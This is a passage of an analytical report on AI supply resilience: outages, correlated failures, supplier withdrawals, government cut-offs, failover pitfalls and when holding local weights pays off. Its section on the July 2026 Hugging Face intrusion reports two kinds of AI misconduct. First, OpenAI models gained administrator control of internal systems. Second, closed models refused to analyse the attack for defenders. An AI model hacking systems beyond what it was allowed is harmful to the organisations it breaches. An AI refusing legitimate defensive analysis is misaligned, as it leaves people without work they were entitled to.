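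| Shared flaw or bias | Helps if the second model lacks the flaw | No help | Helps with a hosted model's filters; may have flaws of its own |

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

AI companies publish figures on how often their services are available. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls Anthropic's early 2026 figure substandard for business software. The later figures in the table, from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, cover the 90 days to early September. An API is the connection through which a customer's software uses a model.

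| Service | Availability over 90 days | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, to late April 2026 | 99.05% | About 20 hours |
| Claude API, to early September | 99.5% | About 11 hours |
| Claude website | 99.4% | About 13 hours |
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | About 8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | 99.94% | About 80 minutes |

These are averages over all models and types of customer, so a particular user may have fared better or worse. Comparing companies is also risky. IsDown's *LLM Providers Status Report* (2026) warns that a company listing more incidents may just be reporting them more openly.

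User complaints provide a longer record. Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted 6 days of high disruption on AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Ookla attributes the rise to rapid growth in use. But typical days improved on ChatGPT, the industry's largest service, where the median number of complaints per day fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, nocode.tech reports.

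A second supplier can cover many of these faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language model services. A supplier with different data centres and networks will usually keep running when another supplier's infrastructure fails.

### When two suppliers fail together

Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time, about as often as the Claude API in early 2026. A customer with one supplier loses 88 hours of service a year. If the two fail independently, both are down 1 per cent of 1 per cent of the time, or 53 minutes a year.

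Now suppose that a fifth of each supplier's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a fault at a cloud company they both use. Shared causes then take both down 0.2 per cent of the time. Each also fails separately 0.8 per cent of the time, and these failures coincide by chance 0.0064 per cent of the time (0.8% × 0.8%). Both are therefore down about 0.206 per cent of the time, roughly twenty times as often as if their failures were independent.

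| Share of failures with a common cause | Both suppliers down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.06% | 5 |
| 20% | 0.21% | 18 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 |

Adding a third supplier that depends on the same cloud company would reduce the 18 hours by only about half an hour. A less reliable backup can reduce downtime more if it fails for different reasons. If the customer's only backup is a local model that is down 5 per cent of the time, but never for the same reason as the main service, the customer is without service for 4.4 hours a year.

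On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that single services commonly fail, but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. Google reported no outage for Gemini, so a customer with Gemini as a backup could have kept working.

The companies' logs allow a rough check on whether their services fail independently. Claude's main incident lasted from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC. A routing error at OpenAI began at about 14:43, and the company applied a fix at 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Both services had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. If they failed independently, their 90-day figures would imply only about three minutes of joint downtime per quarter. But the errors did not affect every user, and some overlap would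 happen by chance because OpenAI listed 19 incidents in August alone.

Nobody has confirmed that the outages had a common cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents that data centre from the same group for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for its own outage but did not connect it to the one in Memphis. Much of the press coverage blamed a Microsoft cloud region, but Notebookcheck found no such fault in Microsoft's public record. It also points out that customers can hardly tell which services depend on the same infrastructure.

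A bank that keeps an open model as a backup could also lose it and its main service together if both run on the same company's cloud. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business produced more than 315,000 complaints in the United States, and Microsoft's cloud had a large failure nine days later.

### Refusals and government orders

Suppliers sometimes drop customers for commercial reasons. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which had acquired the coding tool Cursor, that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It proposed to end supply on 12 November, giving Cursor 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for.

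Cursor had a second supplier. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that Cursor kept access to Claude and that its users could still connect to OpenAI's models through their own accounts. Cursor lost convenience and future OpenAI models, but it could keep operating without holding any model's weights. With 76 days to prepare, even a customer with no backup could have found one.

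But a second closed supplier may have similar reasons to withdraw. IDC notes that Anthropic restricted access for Windsurf, another coding tool, when OpenAI moved to buy it. IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Cursor differently partly because it needs SpaceX's computers. If so, sharing infrastructure with Grok helped keep Claude available to Cursor, though it could also make both models fail together.

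A government order gives less warning, but the June 2026 order covered only two of Anthropic's models, so customers who could manage with another model were able to switch. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* reports that the company, which sells software for managing websites, moved its customers' automated tasks from Fable to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 with no downtime. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* describes a team led by Dan Shipper that had relied on Fable for nearly all its coding and switched to OpenAI's Codex within hours.

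These examples are favourable, and one comes from a company advertising its own service. Other businesses had to stop mid-task. Cosmic's fallback would have failed if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. Shipper's team depended on the US government not restricting OpenAI, and later that month the administration restricted GPT-5.6 as well. For a foreign customer with two American suppliers, the share of government cut-offs that hit both could be well above the one-fifth in the example.

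*Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Z.ai gave companies outside the United States possible replacements within a week. But a company that had not tested these models or prepared computers to run them still had to do both before it could switch.

### Flaws that many users share

A model can keep running and still give bad results. Thoughtworks gives the example of a bank that makes credit decisions with a model hosted in its own country. If the training data underrepresented some groups, the model may misjudge their applications wherever it runs. If twenty banks adopt the same model, all of them may turn down the same people.

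A second model from another developer is more useful here, particularly if the bank runs both and has a person examine the cases where they disagree. This catches only the mistakes the models don't share. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on the answers of competitors' models, so the two models may still have similar biases. The bank therefore needs to test its decisions against real outcomes too.

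### Whether the switch works

Many companies use a gateway, a program that sends each request to one of several AI suppliers and can switch when one fails. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) put such a gateway under heavy load. After a brief error from a supplier, 100 programs all retried at the same fixed interval, so their requests arrived together each time and exceeded the supplier's limit. A quarter of the requests failed permanently. Adding a random delay before each retry avoids this.

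Pandey and Singh also found a fault that ordinary monitoring, which counts errors and delays, would have missed. Two processes handling the same conversation overwrote each other's records, so parts of the conversation disappeared while the gateway reported every request as successful. The researchers noticed only because they were measuring how consistent the model's answers were.

They work for a start-up, and their paper lists only five ways failover can go wrong, without showing how often it does. In the example with a one-fifth common cause, if the switch to the second supplier failed one time in ten, the customer's losses would rise from 18 to 25 hours a year. Regular tests could prevent much of that increase without a third supplier. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 serious incidents, recommends more automatic failover, which saves time only if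 it works.

Running a model locally creates other problems. Thoughtworks points out that even a model that a country trains and hosts itself can go down. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open models and found that the main difficulties lay in the surrounding software, settings and installation more than in the models themselves. The study does not show how often local models fail, because it counted only failures, but it suggests that a ministry needs staff who can repair the system.

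How much quality a company loses by switching to a fallback model depends on the work. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open model in early 2026 was about four months behind the best closed one, a loss most offices could tolerate for a few weeks. However, instructions refined for one model may work less well with another, which a general index doesn't measure. A company can check for this by testing the fallback on its own past work.

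An adequate fallback for a fixed task also gets cheaper over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth in two years. Some free models already run on ordinary equipment. Notebookcheck mentions one from Meta, Muse Glimmer, that needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It is much less capable than the large cloud models, but a small office might find it good enough for drafting letters during an outage.

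### Defending against the July 2026 intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a local model helping in an emergency. The attacking OpenAI models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, then-unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code.

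Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate serious warnings from the many harmless ones. Later, when closed models would not analyse the attack, staff used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct what happened, identify which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and distinguish real damage from decoys.

GLM-5.2 was much weaker at hacking than the models whose work it analysed. Understanding a record of an attack evidently takes less skill than carrying one out, so a defender investigating an attack may not need a local model as strong as the attacker's. A defender trying to find unknown flaws before an attacker does might still need one. Hugging Face estimated the time saved itself, and it did not compare GLM-5.2 with a closed model with its filters off.

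A second closed service might not have helped. Hugging Face refers to the safety filters of "the providers", which suggests that more than one company's models refused, although Brookings names only Anthropic's. If several companies' models did refuse, their filters shared a flaw, and switching between them would have wasted time.

OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, which may prevent such refusals next time. ORF Middle East objects that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the strongest American models for cyber security, and that nobody drawing up a list can predict who will be attacked next. Hugging Face itself joined after its attack. Faster approval would partly meet this objection, but the victim would still have to send sensitive material to an outside company.

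The wider evidence on defensive AI is encouraging but has little bearing on who should hold the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average, though those organisations may also have had better staff and larger budgets. They also suggest that AI now finds software flaws faster than organisations can repair them. An organisation with a backlog of known flaws gains more from people to fix them than from a stronger model that finds more.

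### Who gains from holding weights

A local copy is worth paying for only if the outages it prevents would cost more than the chips it runs on. Suppose a company already has the two suppliers with a one-fifth common cause, and adds an independent local model that works 95 per cent of the time. The local model prevents about 17 hours of outage a year. At the earlier illustrative price of $3 an hour per chip, the 64 chips for a model like Kimi K3 cost about $1.7 million a year. By this rough calculation, the local model pays for itself only if an hour without AI costs the company about $100,000 or more. For a model that runs on two chips, the threshold is about $3,000 an hour.

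The result changes if the company also expects a government to cut off both suppliers for nineteen days once every ten years. That adds an average of 46 hours of outage a year, and the large local model then pays for itself if an outage costs the company about $28,000 an hour. This break-even figure would be lower if the company used the chips for other work between emergencies, and higher if the local model did the job badly.

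An American software company or retailer will therefore usually gain as much from a second service as from a local copy, provided it tests the switch and chooses a supplier with different infrastructure. The same is true of most foreign firms whose work can wait a few weeks. A Swedish hospital or a Japanese power company has more reason to hold weights, because losing both American suppliers could interrupt urgent work. A second service from a European developer might protect either about as well if it also avoided American clouds, but few providers can promise that.

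Security teams gain the most from a local model. They need a model that accepts requests that look dangerous and keeps evidence inside the organisation, and they may need it when the network is down. They also have staff who can keep it running. Military and intelligence agencies are in a similar position, though a guarded copy of a closed model may suit them better than an open model.

A cyber-defence agency that wants to find flaws before the strongest attackers do is harder to protect from a cut-off, because a stored open model would leave it with a weaker tool. A second frontier developer or a credible access guarantee would serve it better. The hospital, the power company and most security teams can use weights that are already public, so their protection does not depend on anyone publishing a more dangerous model.
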